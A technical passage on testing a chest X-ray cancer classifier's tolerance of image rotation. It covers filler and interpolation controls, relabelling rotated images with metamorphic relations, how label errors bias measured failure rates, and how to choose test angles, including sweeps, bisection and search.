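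A verification team should therefore find out which filler the developers used in training. If the team uses the same one, the test may overstate how well the classifier handles rotation, since hospital X-rays don't come with that filler. Running the sweep with two fillers and reporting both results helps guard against this with little extra work.

Content lost from the frame did not explain the errors that Engstrom and colleagues found. They surrounded the photographs with black so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the padded versions. With ordinary training, these networks classified 12% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at all 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees, compared with 25% without the padding.

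Filler can also reveal the angle. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been turned. Leaving the corners black instead of cropping them out reduced one network's average error from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees but did not change another's. Learning the angle would not help a cancer classifier unless the angle is correlated with the disease in its training data. Developers can create this correlation by accident if they rotate only the cancer images to make up for having too few, because black corners then become a sign of cancer. In the sweep, sensitivity would then hold steady or even rise with the angle. A sweep of images without cancer would reveal the problem, because false alarms would rise.

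### Where in the pipeline to rotate

The product processes the stored X-ray before passing it to the classifier, usually by shrinking the image and rescaling its brightness. A team can rotate the stored image before these steps or the smaller image after them, but the results differ.

Rotating the stored image before the product shrinks it reduces the effect of interpolation blur. If the stored image is 3,000 pixels wide and shows a field 43 centimetres across, one pixel covers 0.14 millimetres, and shrinking the image removes most of the blur. At 224 pixels, one pixel covers 1.9 millimetres and a 10-millimetre nodule is only about five pixels wide, so blur from rotating at that size can hide its outline. Rotating the stored image is also closer to a real tilt, which is present before the product receives the image. Woehrer also rotated and cropped images before resizing and normalising them.

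*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) reports that, even without rotation, a classifier's top answer changed for some images when they were resized to the same final size by a different route. The test used no labels, so it does not show that accuracy fell. Because the resizing route can change the answer, a team should run the rotated images through the product's actual processing code rather than an imitation of it.

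Filler can also change an image's brightness. Many X-rays have 12-bit pixels, with 4,096 levels of grey, which products often convert to 8 bits, or 256 levels. The reporting system in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) does this by mapping each image's darkest value to 0 and its brightest to 255. If an X-ray runs from 300 to 3,900, a pixel of 1,200 becomes 64. If filler with a value of 0 is added before the conversion, the same pixel becomes 78, and the brightness of the whole chest changes. The team can prevent this by filling with the image's own minimum.

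A pixel value of zero is not always black, either. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows files in which the lowest value displays as white. Normalisation often subtracts an average brightness, which makes zero a mid-grey.

The rotation formula is also correct only if pixels are square. Suppose a product squeezes an X-ray of 2,400 by 3,000 pixels into 224 by 224, and a team then rotates the resized image by 15 degrees. This corresponds to tilting the patient's spine by 12.1 degrees and the line of the shoulders by 18.5, which skews the chest, so the test no longer matches the requirement. Rotating the stored image instead avoids the error if its pixels are square. Otherwise, the software has to convert positions to millimetres first.

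Many X-rays also carry text in the picture, such as an "L" or "R" to mark the patient's side. Rotation tilts the text or pushes it out of the frame. Classifiers can depend on such marks. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a photograph classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on about a fifth of the horse pictures. It missed a horse when the researchers removed the watermark, and labelled a sports car "horse" when they added it. If a cancer classifier relied on a label that bedside X-rays carry, tilting the label could lower the score even if tilting the chest did not. The team can blank out the text in every copy, including the upright one, and compare the results with those from the same copies with the text left in.

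### Separating tilt from its side effects

Each control image contains one side effect of rotation, but the chest stays upright. The sensitivities in the table are invented to show how a team might read them.

| Image | Chest tilted | Interpolated | Filler | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | No | 95% |
| Original shifted by half a pixel across and down | No | Once | No | 94% |
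| Rotated 15 degrees on an enlarged canvas, then back | No | Twice | No | 93% |
| Original with the 15-degree filler triangles painted on | No | No | Yes | 89% |
| Rotated 15 degrees | Yes | Once | Yes | 87% |

Here the classifier loses 8 points at 15 degrees, but it loses 6 of them when only the corners change. The team should change how it handles the corners and repeat the sweep before concluding that the classifier cannot tolerate tilt. The separate losses need not add up to the total, because the classifier may detect a blurred nodule in an upright image but miss it in a tilted one.

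Rotating an image forward and back blurs it twice, so this check overstates the blur in the sweep. If the classifier remains accurate on these images, blur is unlikely to explain its errors at 15 degrees. If accuracy drops, the half-pixel shift is a fairer check because it interpolates only once. It gives all four neighbouring pixels equal weight, which produces the strongest blur possible in a single bilinear step.

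The filler control can use two sets of triangles, each painted on an upright image. The triangles from a 15-degree anticlockwise rotation put the filler where the anticlockwise copy has it. The triangles from a 15-degree clockwise rotation hide exactly the content that the anticlockwise rotation pushes out of the frame. If only the clockwise triangles lower sensitivity, the problem is missing anatomy.

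*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies controls of this kind to chest X-rays in a study of software that detects AI-generated images. The researchers shrank X-rays to 192, 128 or 64 pixels and resized them back to 256, blanked out borders 4 and 26 pixels wide, and saved copies at four levels of JPEG compression. They set their criterion for success before the test. A rotation team should likewise decide beforehand how large a loss on a control image would make it distrust the sweep.

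JPEG compression needs a separate control. It processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid that rotates with the image. Woehrer found that some networks used this grid to estimate the angle. One had an average error of 2.84 degrees, which rose to 24.45 when he saved the rotated test photographs as JPEGs again. He also tested the network on random noise, which has no upright orientation. When the noise contained a strong grid, 96.1% of the network's estimates came within 5 degrees of the grid angle, compared with 12.9% when it contained no grid, which is close to the 11.1% expected by chance. If the source X-rays have been through JPEG compression, a team can save all 31 versions again in the same way and check whether the results change.

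### Generating and recording the set

The procedure below uses bilinear interpolation and treats anticlockwise angles as positive. W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, and sx and sy are the width and height of one pixel in millimetres.

```
for each source image S:
    read S at full bit depth, with W, H, sx, sy
    blank out text, if the test plan says so
    for angle in -15, -14, ..., 15:
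        for each output pixel (col, row):
            x  = (col - (W-1)/2) * sx
            y  = ((H-1)/2 - row) * sy
            xs =  x*cos(angle) + y*sin(angle)
            ys = -x*sin(angle) + y*cos(angle)
            source_col = xs/sx + (W-1)/2
            source_row = (H-1)/2 - ys/sy
            if (source_col, source_row) lies inside S:
                output = bilinear(S, source_col, source_row)
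            else:
                output = filler
        save the output without lossy compression
        write its generation record
```

Two quick checks catch most mistakes. At 0 degrees, the output must match the input pixel for pixel. A square image turned by 90 degrees must contain the same pixels in new places, with the top of the chest on the left. If the top is on the right, the sign of the angle is wrong, which is an easy mistake because image rows are numbered from the top down.

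For each derived image, the generation record should hold:

- the source image's identifier, the patient's study code, and a hash of the source file (a short code that changes if the file does)
- the angle, its direction, and the centre of rotation
- the interpolation rule, and any smoothing before it
- the filler's type and value, and the size of any crop, canvas or mask
- the point in the pipeline where the rotation took place
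- bit depth and pixel size, before and after
- any text that the team blanked out
- the name and version of every software library, and of the product's own processing code
- a hash of the finished image
- the expected answer, and the rule that produced it

Library versions and option settings matter because the name of an interpolation rule does not fix its result. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, states that the same interpolation algorithm can differ between packages. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) attributes some of the differences between two common image libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, to how they round. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) notes that newer versions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, have an option for the smoothing that prevents false patterns when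 an image shrinks.

A complete record also makes it unnecessary to store every image. At 3,000 by 3,000 pixels and two bytes per pixel, the 12,400 images in the example would take up about 220 gigabytes. The team could instead keep the 400 originals, the code and the records, regenerate any image when needed, and use its hash to confirm that it is identical to the one the classifier was tested on.

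## Giving each rotated image its correct label

Each of the 12,000 rotated copies in the example needs a correct label. Having radiologists diagnose all of them would be wasteful, so the team derives each copy's label from its source image's label. This step, called relabelling, requires knowing how the correct label changes when the image is rotated.

### The assumption behind a derived label

A tester normally needs an oracle, a way of knowing the correct output for each input. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from old ones whose outputs looked right, so that testers could manage without an oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Nobody can easily confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, but the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A.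 If the program gives two different distances, it contains an error.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that states how the correct output should change, if at all, when the input changes in a given way. *HOMRS* (2021) uses the example of the sine function, where adding π to the angle reverses the sign of the result, so sin(x + π) = −sin(x).

For images, let T_θ be a rotation of the image by θ degrees and L_θ the matching change to the label. If f is the unknown function that links images to their correct labels, the relation is:

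f(T_θ(x)) = L_θ(f(x))

L_θ leaves a diagnosis unchanged but rotates the coordinates of a nodule by θ. Before running any test, the team assumes that L_θ(y) is the correct label for the rotated image, where y is the source label. The test compares the classifier's answer on the rotated image with L_θ(y). If the assumption is false for some image, a classifier that answers correctly will fail on it.

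*TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing image classifiers, covers only cases in which the label stays the same. It treats changes such as rotation as "expected invariances" and sorts them into severity levels, such as rotation up to 10 degrees. This suits a yes-or-no diagnosis but not a label such as a box, which moves with the image. The broader definition in *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) allows any relation between inputs and outputs that must hold if the program is correct, and lets the tester attach conditions on the inputs.

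Chen and colleagues point out that the rule about distances fails in a network with one-way streets. Rotation also preserves the label only within limits, which depend on what the image shows. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) rotates photographs of objects by up to 90 degrees each way, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, set the limits by eye for small pictures of clothing. They started with a wide range, looked at randomly transformed samples, and narrowed the range until they judged that the pictures kept their meaning, a judgment that could easily lead two people to different angles.

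In the chest X-ray example, the requirement specifies both the range of rotation and the expected answer. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) splits each requirement into a precondition, which determines the test inputs, and a postcondition, which determines the acceptable outputs. Here the precondition is a frontal X-ray of an adult with lung cancer, turned by up to 15 degrees, and the postcondition is a cancer score at or above the threshold. If the software also had to locate the tumour, the postcondition would need to include the angle.

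### Rules for each type of label

The table gives the rule for each type of label when software turns a 224 by 224 image by θ about its centre.

| Label | Rule | Error from copying the old label |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis for the whole image | Keep it | None, if the disease is still visible |
| Point, such as the centre of a nodule | Apply the rotation formula to its coordinates | 21 pixels at 15 degrees, for a point 80 pixels from the centre |
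| Outline or mask | Rotate each point of the outline, or rotate the mask like an image | At 15 degrees, the mask misses a 10-millimetre nodule completely if it is more than about 20 pixels from the centre |
| Upright bounding box | Rotate the outline, then draw the tightest box around it | The box stays behind when the lesion moves |
| Side of the body, such as "left lung" | Keep it | None |
| Half of the picture | Work it out again from the rotated position | A lesion near the midline can end up in the other half |
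| Image orientation, such as "4 degrees clockwise" | Add θ, counting anticlockwise as positive | θ |
| Angle between two parts of the body | Keep it | None |
| Angle between a part of the body and the edge of the image | Add θ | θ |

The error for a point is 2d × sin(θ ÷ 2), where d is its distance from the centre of the image and θ is the rotation angle. At 1.9 millimetres per pixel, an error of 21 pixels is about 4 centimetres in the patient, far enough to put the label in a different part of the lung.

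A mask marks each pixel as lesion or not lesion. Rotating it with bilinear interpolation gives border pixels meaningless values such as 0.4, so nearest-neighbour interpolation is the better choice. The corners of the rotated mask should be "not lesion". But if the team fills the corners of the picture by reflection, a mirrored nodule may appear there without a label, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

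Labels for the side of the body are easy to confuse with labels for the half of the picture. On a frontal X-ray, the patient's left lung appears on the right of the picture. Suppose that lung contains a nodule 20 pixels right of the picture's vertical midline and 80 pixels above its centre. A 15-degree anticlockwise rotation moves the nodule just left of that midline, so the label "right half of the picture" becomes wrong even though the nodule is still in the left lung.

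Unlike a rotation, a mirror flip swaps left and right, and developers often combine the two. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* describes training on chest X-rays with random rotations of up to 20 degrees and a 50% chance of a mirror flip. A verification team that reuses such code must swap "left" and "right" in the label of every flipped copy. Correctly labeled mirrored data can be useful. In *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, software used eye movements to identify which ear was causing a patient's vertigo. Adding mirrored samples raised its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 91.6% to 94.0%.

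Rotation alone does not change a nodule's diameter, but if the team also resizes the image, by shrinking an expanded canvas or enlarging a crop, it must rescale any measurements in pixels.

### Why a rotated box is the wrong size

A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains an object. Suppose a radiologist has drawn a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high around a lesion, and the team rotates the image by 15 degrees. The box is now tilted. If the detector can only draw upright boxes, the obvious solution is to put a new upright box around the tilted one:

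- width = 40 cos 15° + 20 sin 15° = 43.8
- height = 40 sin 15° + 20 cos 15° = 29.7

The new box has an area of 1,300 square pixels, about 1.6 times the original's 800. The lesion is the same size, but the new box is larger because it encloses the empty corners of the old box as well as the lesion.

The right size depends on the lesion's shape, which the original box does not record. The table gives the tightest box around each of four shapes after a 15-degree anticlockwise rotation. All four fit the same 40 by 20 box before the rotation. The last column gives the overlap between each tightest box and the 43.8 by 29.7 box, using the usual measure, intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

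| Shape of the lesion | Tightest box after rotation | IoU with the 43.8 by 29.7 box |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle that fills the box | 43.8 by 29.7 | 1.00 |
| Thin streak from bottom left to top right | 33.5 by 29.7 | 0.76 |
| Ellipse | 39.0 by 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Thin streak from top left to bottom right | 43.8 by 9.0 | 0.30 |

Detection tests usually count a box as correct if its IoU with the label reaches a threshold such as 0.50 or 0.75. A detector that draws a perfect box around the ellipse scores 0.66 against the oversized label. It would score 0.83 at 5 degrees and 0.72 at 10. With a threshold of 0.75, it would fail from 9 degrees onwards, which would look like poor rotation tolerance. A detector that drew the oversized box would score 1.00.

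The oversized label could itself break a safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement for pedestrian detection that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. For the elliptical lesion, the oversized label is 12% too wide and 35% too tall.

The original box cannot be reused as the label for the rotated image. Its IoU with the correct box is 0.89 when the ellipse lies at the centre of the image, but less than 0.01 when the ellipse lies 80 pixels to the right of the centre.

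The team can avoid all these errors by rotating the lesion's outline and then drawing the tightest box around the result. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, call these perfect labels. Many data sets contain boxes but no outlines, and developers have commonly rotated the original box and drawn a new upright box around it. Kalra and colleagues suggest instead treating the object as the largest ellipse that fits in the original box. They trained detectors with labels from each of these two methods on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and used true outlines to label the rotated test images. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that combines detection and location.

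| Training labels | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the tilted box | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Box around the tilted ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |

Poor relabelling in training therefore made the detectors much less tolerant of rotation. The ellipse is less suitable for test labels because it is still a guess. In a simulation with random shapes, its boxes averaged an IoU of about 0.73 with the correct ones. A verification team with 400 source images can reasonably ask radiologists to outline each lesion once, then derive all 31 of its boxes from that outline.

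Some detectors draw tilted boxes, which have an angle as well as a position, width and height. For these detectors, the team can rotate the original box without enlarging it. A tilted box can also contain much less background than an upright one. In *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box* (2017), background made up about 60% of the upright box around a ship lying near 45 degrees.

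### When the old label stops being true

Rotation can move a lesion out of the frame, depending on its position. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, points within 112 pixels of the centre always stay inside the frame, but points farther out may not. A nodule 60 pixels right of the centre and 105 above it leaves the frame after a 15-degree anticlockwise rotation but stays well inside after a 15-degree clockwise one. If both copies keep the label "cancer", the classifier may appear more accurate on clockwise rotations only because the anticlockwise copy no longer contains the nodule.

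Changing the label to "no cancer" is risky too, because the rest of the image may show other signs of the disease, such as fluid around the lung. It is safer to calculate how much of the lesion's area remains in the frame and exclude copies below a minimum the team chose before the test, say 90%. The team then has to report how many images remain at each angle. If 400 remain at 0 degrees and only 388 at 15, the two sensitivities are measured on slightly different groups of patients. The team can also compute both sensitivities on the 388 images that remain at both angles.

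Blur from rotation can leave a label correct but impossible to determine from the image. A patient with biopsy-confirmed cancer still has cancer however blurred the image becomes, but in a small image, interpolation may remove the detail that separates a nodule from a blood vessel. If the classifier then misses the cancer, the error reflects how the team made the image more than how the classifier handles tilt. A radiologist can identify such a case by finding the nodule in the upright version at the same resolution but not in the rotated one.

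Orientation can also be part of the diagnosis. In about 1 in 10,000 live births, according to *Flipping the Script*, the heart and other organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient* notes that doctors commonly read these X-rays as normal because they assume the film is reversed. Flipping a normal chest X-ray left to right produces an image of this condition, so the label "normal" is no longer correct. A 15-degree rotation cannot do this, but it can change the correct label for software that checks positioning, because an X-ray that was acceptably straight may become too tilted.

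Photographs of skin, like tissue slides, have no natural upright position, because the angle of a mole depends on how the clinician held the camera. A diagnosis such as "melanoma" should therefore stay the same at every angle of rotation. For square images, the team can begin with rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which need no interpolation or filler and crop nothing.

Labels that depend on position still need to be checked after rotation. For example, a tile from a tissue slide might count as "tumour" only if its central square contains tumour cells. Rotating the tile by 45 degrees replaces about 17% of the tissue in that square. If the only tumour cells were in a corner of the square, the rotation moves them outside it and the label becomes wrong.

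### Checking the labels

Software can check every label for basic errors:

- At 0 degrees, the new label must be identical to the old one.
- Each rotated point must be as far from the centre as it was before.
- Each bounding box must contain the whole rotated outline and touch it on all four sides.
- The part of the lesion inside the frame must exceed the agreed minimum.

These checks would not catch a label rotated in the wrong direction. For a point 80 pixels from the centre, this mistake misplaces the label by 41 pixels at 15 degrees and not at all at 0, so the resulting drop in performance looks like a real weakness. The team can detect it by painting a bright dot at the labelled point in a few source images, rotating them, and comparing the dot's new position with the new label.

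No geometric rule can confirm that a radiologist would still see the cancer, so the team also needs a clinician to review a random sample. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this for MRI scans but do not give a sample size. If the clinician finds no errors in n images, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. The team needs 59 images without an error to rule out a rate of 5% or more, 149 for 2%, and 299 for 1%. One error in 299 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

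This calculation assumes that the images are independent. Thirty copies of one patient's X-ray are not independent, so the team should pick 299 of the 400 patients and one random angle for each. It can then add a separate sample of the images most likely to be wrong, such as those at 14 and 15 degrees with lesions near the border.

How the images are presented to reviewers can also affect the labels. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) hid each image's origin and the classifier's answer from reviewers, then asked them whether the image was a valid example of its class. Telling radiologists that the class is "cancer" could encourage them to see cancer, so the team should mix in rotated images without cancer and ask for a diagnosis. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets reviewers answer "Unsure" and measures how well they agree.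 A high share of unsure answers at 15 degrees, but not at 0, would suggest that rotation has made the images too hard to read.

### How often generated test images have the wrong label

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five tools that alter or generate images to make a classifier fail. Two of the 220 people recruited online judged each image. An image was valid if people could assign it to one of the classifier's categories. It kept its label if that category was the original one. The table gives the range of results across the tools, excluding images on which the two people disagreed.

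| Images | Valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81–100% | 54–99% |
| House numbers | 61–96% | 9–79% |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 60–100% | 83–100% |

On average, only 38% of valid house-number images kept their label. With one tool, 90% of the images were valid, but only 9% kept the original digit. The classifier had often given a reasonable answer to an image that now showed a different digit.

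Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, which compare a new image with the classifier's training data. The validators' results matched people's judgments of validity 78% of the time, but the validators did not check whether the label was still right. They also rejected about two-thirds of the readable digits from one tool because the backgrounds were no longer completely black. A validator trained on upright X-rays might similarly reject rotated ones because of the filler in their corners.

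Later studies found similarly wide variation. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people judged images from three types of generative model. Depending on the model and task, 23% to 100% of the images that caused errors were valid, and 18% to 100% of the valid ones kept their label. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* reports that reviewers accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) when the generator ran without regularization, which limits how far its images can differ from typical ones. With mild to moderate regularization, they accepted up to 80%.

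These rates probably overstate the problem for rotated X-rays. The tools redraw parts of the picture or add noise, whereas a small rotation mostly moves what is already there. The reviewers also saw only images that the classifier got wrong, and wrong labels are more common among those.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, looked at both random images and failures. Their tool changes details of a photograph that should not affect its label, such as the colour of a bird. In a random sample of 300 images, all but one kept their label. Among 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 had got wrong, reviewers considered only 82.7% valid. These results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 failed on 53% of all the images, so if 17.3% of those failures were invalid, about 9% of all images should have been invalid, including about 28 in the random sample. Perhaps the reviewers applied a stricter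 standard to one of the samples. A team that reviews both random images and failures should therefore ask the same question about both, and mix them so that reviewers cannot tell which is which.

### How wrong labels change the measured failure rate

For a yes-or-no label, let m be the classifier's true failure rate and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured failure rate is:

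M = m(1 − e) + e(1 − m) = m + e(1 − 2m)

The measured failure rate includes both real failures on correctly labeled images and correct answers that the test counts as failures because the label is wrong. If the true failure rate is 5% and 2% of the labels are wrong, the measured rate is 6.8%, and more than a quarter of the recorded failures are false. This share grows as the classifier improves.

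How label errors affect a rotation sweep depends on where they come from. An error in a source label carries over to all 31 versions of that image. Such errors are common enough to matter. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, found X-rays that people had assigned to the wrong side of the body. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Source errors lower measured performance by a similar amount at every angle, so they could cause a classifier to fail a fixed threshold without creating a false drop between 0 and 15 degrees.

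Labelling errors usually increase with the angle, so they look like intolerance of rotation. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of visible cancers at every angle, but 12 of the 400 lesions leave the frame at 15 degrees and their images are still labelled as cancer. If the classifier raises a false alarm on about 1 in 10 images without a visible cancer, its measured sensitivity at 15 degrees is about 92%, and the drop of about 3 points comes entirely from the wrong labels.

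Wrong labels can also hide failures. If developers and testers use the same faulty code for bounding boxes, the detector may learn to draw oversized boxes and still score highly. The verification team should write its own relabelling code, or at least test the shared code with the painted dots and known outlines.

A team that reviews the recorded failures can correct part of the bias. Baresi and colleagues multiplied their average failure rate of 47.0% by the 82.7% of failures that reviewers considered valid, to get 38.9%. The correction is rough, because they measured the 82.7% on one classifier and applied it to the average of three. It also leaves invalid images in the total and misses any failures that were recorded as passes because of wrong labels.

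Some labels will remain in doubt after review. The team can then calculate the result twice, once with every doubtful image counted as a failure and once without those images. Suppose the classifier is right on 365 of 388 images with clear labels at 15 degrees, and another 12 images have doubtful labels. Its sensitivity is 91.3% in the first calculation and 94.1% in the second. Both are above a required 90%, so the doubtful labels do not affect whether the score reaches it.

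## Choosing which angles and combinations to test

The simplest rotation sweep uses evenly spaced angles. In the running example, testing each of 400 X-rays at 31 whole-degree angles takes 12,400 runs, or about ten minutes at 20 images per second. The team therefore has time for many more tests and has to decide which ones to add.

### Even steps or random angles

To justify the step between its test angles, as Hawkins and colleagues ask, the team could start by calculating how far each step moves points in the image. When a 224 by 224 image is rotated by 1 degree, a nodule that is 80 pixels from the centre moves by 1.4 pixels, and the midpoint of each edge moves by about 2 pixels. A half-degree step moves every point within 112 pixels of the centre by at most one pixel.

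A small movement can still change a classifier's answer, so the team should also measure how many failures a 1-degree step misses. It could test 100 of the X-rays at every half degree and count the images that the classifier gets wrong at least once. If the whole-degree angles reveal 8 such images and the half-degree angles add only one more, a 1-degree step misses few failures, but if they add six more, the step is too coarse.

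Random angles are the main alternative. Suppose the classifier misses the cancer in one X-ray only within a narrow band of angles, such as 6.2 to 6.9 degrees. The table shows the chance that a test of that X-ray includes at least one angle in the band, if the band could lie anywhere in the range.

| Width of the band | 31 even angles | 31 random angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3° | 30% | 27% |
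| 1° | 100% | 65% |
| 2° | 100% | 88% |

Evenly spaced angles work better than random ones, which leave gaps and clusters. However, an even sweep tests every patient at the same 31 angles and misses those in between, such as 7.5 degrees. Using different random angles for each patient spreads the tests across the whole range. If the team draws these angles from the tilts it measured in the hospital's archive, the share of correct answers also directly estimates the random-angle criterion.

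The team can combine the two by keeping the 1-degree spacing but shifting the list by a random fraction of a degree for each patient. One patient's angles might run from −14.7 to 14.3, and another's from −14.2 to 14.8. Each patient is still tested at an angle within every band at least 1 degree wide. But the results now give sensitivity for intervals, such as 7 to 8 degrees, rather than for exact angles, such as 7 degrees. If the requirement specifies whole-degree angles, the team therefore still needs the even sweep to decide whether the classifier meets it, and can use the shifted sweep as an additional check.

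### Testing at the limits and beyond

Hawkins and colleagues advise testers to examine boundary cases and cases they already know to be difficult. The boundaries here include 15 degrees in each direction and the largest angle the developers used in training. If that angle was 10 degrees, performance may start to fall soon after it, and tests at every half degree from 10 to 12 would show how quickly.

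Tests just outside the required range are also useful, because they show whether sensitivity declines slowly or collapses past the limit. Testing 16, 17, 18 and 20 degrees in both directions adds 3,200 runs. The results do not count towards the verdict, because the requirement stops at 15 degrees. However, a collapse at 16 degrees would matter to a hospital whose estimate of its largest tilts could easily be a degree or two too low.

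### Refining around failures

After the even sweep, the team can add tests where the classifier's answers change. If it is right about an X-ray at 7 degrees and wrong at 8, testing at 7.5 degrees halves the gap in which the change happens. Repeating this step, a method called bisection, narrows the gap further. The procedure below applies bisection to every gap in the sweep.

```
for each source image:
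    for angle in -15, -14, ..., 15:
        run the classifier and store its score
        right[angle] = (answer matches expected answer)
    gaps = every pair of neighbouring angles
    while gaps remain:
        take a pair (a, b) out of gaps
        if b - a <= 0.125: go to the next pair
        changed = (right[a] differs from right[b])
        close   = (score at a or b is within the margin
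                   of the threshold)
        if changed or close:
            m = (a + b) / 2
            run the classifier at m and store the result
            put (a, m) and (m, b) into gaps
```

Suppose the classifier's answer changes twice on each of 40 of the 400 X-rays. Narrowing each change to an eighth of a degree takes three runs, so all 80 changes take 240. An even sweep in steps of an eighth of a degree would take 96,400 runs. The "close" condition adds runs because it also searches gaps where the classifier is right at both ends but only by a small margin. The team sets this margin beforehand, for example at 0.05 on a score from 0 to 1.

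Bisection without the sweep can badly overestimate rotation tolerance. Suppose the classifier misses a cancer from 3 to 5 degrees and again from 12 to 15. A tester who starts with a correct answer at 0 and a wrong one at 15 would try 7.5 (right), 11.25 (right), 13.125 (wrong) and 12.1875 (wrong), and close in on 12. The tester would conclude that the classifier handles this image correctly up to 12 degrees, without having tested any angle between 0 and 7.5. Bisection finds one point where the answer changes, and this marks the limit of tolerance only if the classifier stays wrong at every angle beyond its first failure.

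Real classifiers can fail at one angle and classify correctly again at a larger one. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the failing angles for 50 random photographs, the angles did not form one continuous range. The even sweep reduces the risk of missing a failure by checking each degree first, but it would still miss one from 3.2 to 3.8 degrees if the scores at 3 and 4 were comfortably above the threshold. Only a proof that covers the whole interval could rule out such a failure.

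Hawkins and colleagues give an example of isolated failures. A neural network predicts a car's stopping distance from the weather, and testers try evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation. The network is safe everywhere except at three points. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the testers may need more data around these points to find exactly which conditions cause the failures.

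Isolated failures also suggest that the sweep missed others elsewhere in the range. Suppose a rotation sweep in 1-degree steps finds three isolated failures, and refinement shows that each failing band is about a third of a degree wide. A 1-degree sweep hits only about one in three bands of that width, so there are probably around nine in total. The team should repeat the whole sweep with a smaller step, as well as looking more closely at the three bands it found.

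The team should exclude the extra runs from the sensitivity figures because it chose them for being near failures. Sensitivity at 7.5 degrees would look far too low if it were calculated only from X-rays for which the classifier's answer changed between 7 and 8 degrees.

### Searching for harmful angles

Search methods use the classifier's responses to look for failures with fewer runs. In their 2017 study, Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of finding a harmful rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to about 10% of the image's width or height:

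- Grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts.
- Random search tried 10 combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst.
- Gradient search started from a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error.

The table shows the share of images that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly. A lower figure means a more effective search.

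| Images | Unaltered | Gradient search | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Engstrom and colleagues found more failures with ten random guesses of angle and shift than with 200 gradient steps. They plotted the error against angle and shift for a few images and found many small peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. Gradient search usually works well for attacks that change pixel values, but that is little evidence of how well it will work for rotation.

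With rotation alone, the CIFAR-10 network classified 75.4% of photographs correctly when each was tested at one random angle, but 25% correctly at every one of the 31 angles.

*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) used a contextual bandit to choose how to alter each photograph. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward and gradually favours the options with the highest rewards. A contextual bandit also takes the situation into account, in this case a description of each photograph in 512 numbers. It had 59 options across seven kinds of change, including rotation by up to 90 degrees each way in 5-degree steps.

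The bandit received a reward when the change it chose altered the classifier's answer. For rotation, the reward was 10,000 at 5 degrees and halved with each further step, which steered the bandit towards the smallest harmful angle. It tested each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs once, whereas trying every option on every photograph would have taken 590,000 runs. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original photographs, 72.9% after randomly chosen changes and 54.0% after changes chosen by the bandit.

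The study also found that rotations of at least 10 degrees changed the classification of more than 10% of the source images. This figure measures prediction-preservation, so it includes any classifications that changed from wrong to right. The search used 5-degree steps, so it could not detect failures at angles smaller than 5 degrees.

Sensitivity to rotation also varied widely between categories. At 30 degrees, the classifier misclassified 69% of deer images but only 18% of cat images. If kinds of lung cancer differed as much, an average over all 400 X-rays could hide a high error rate for one kind.

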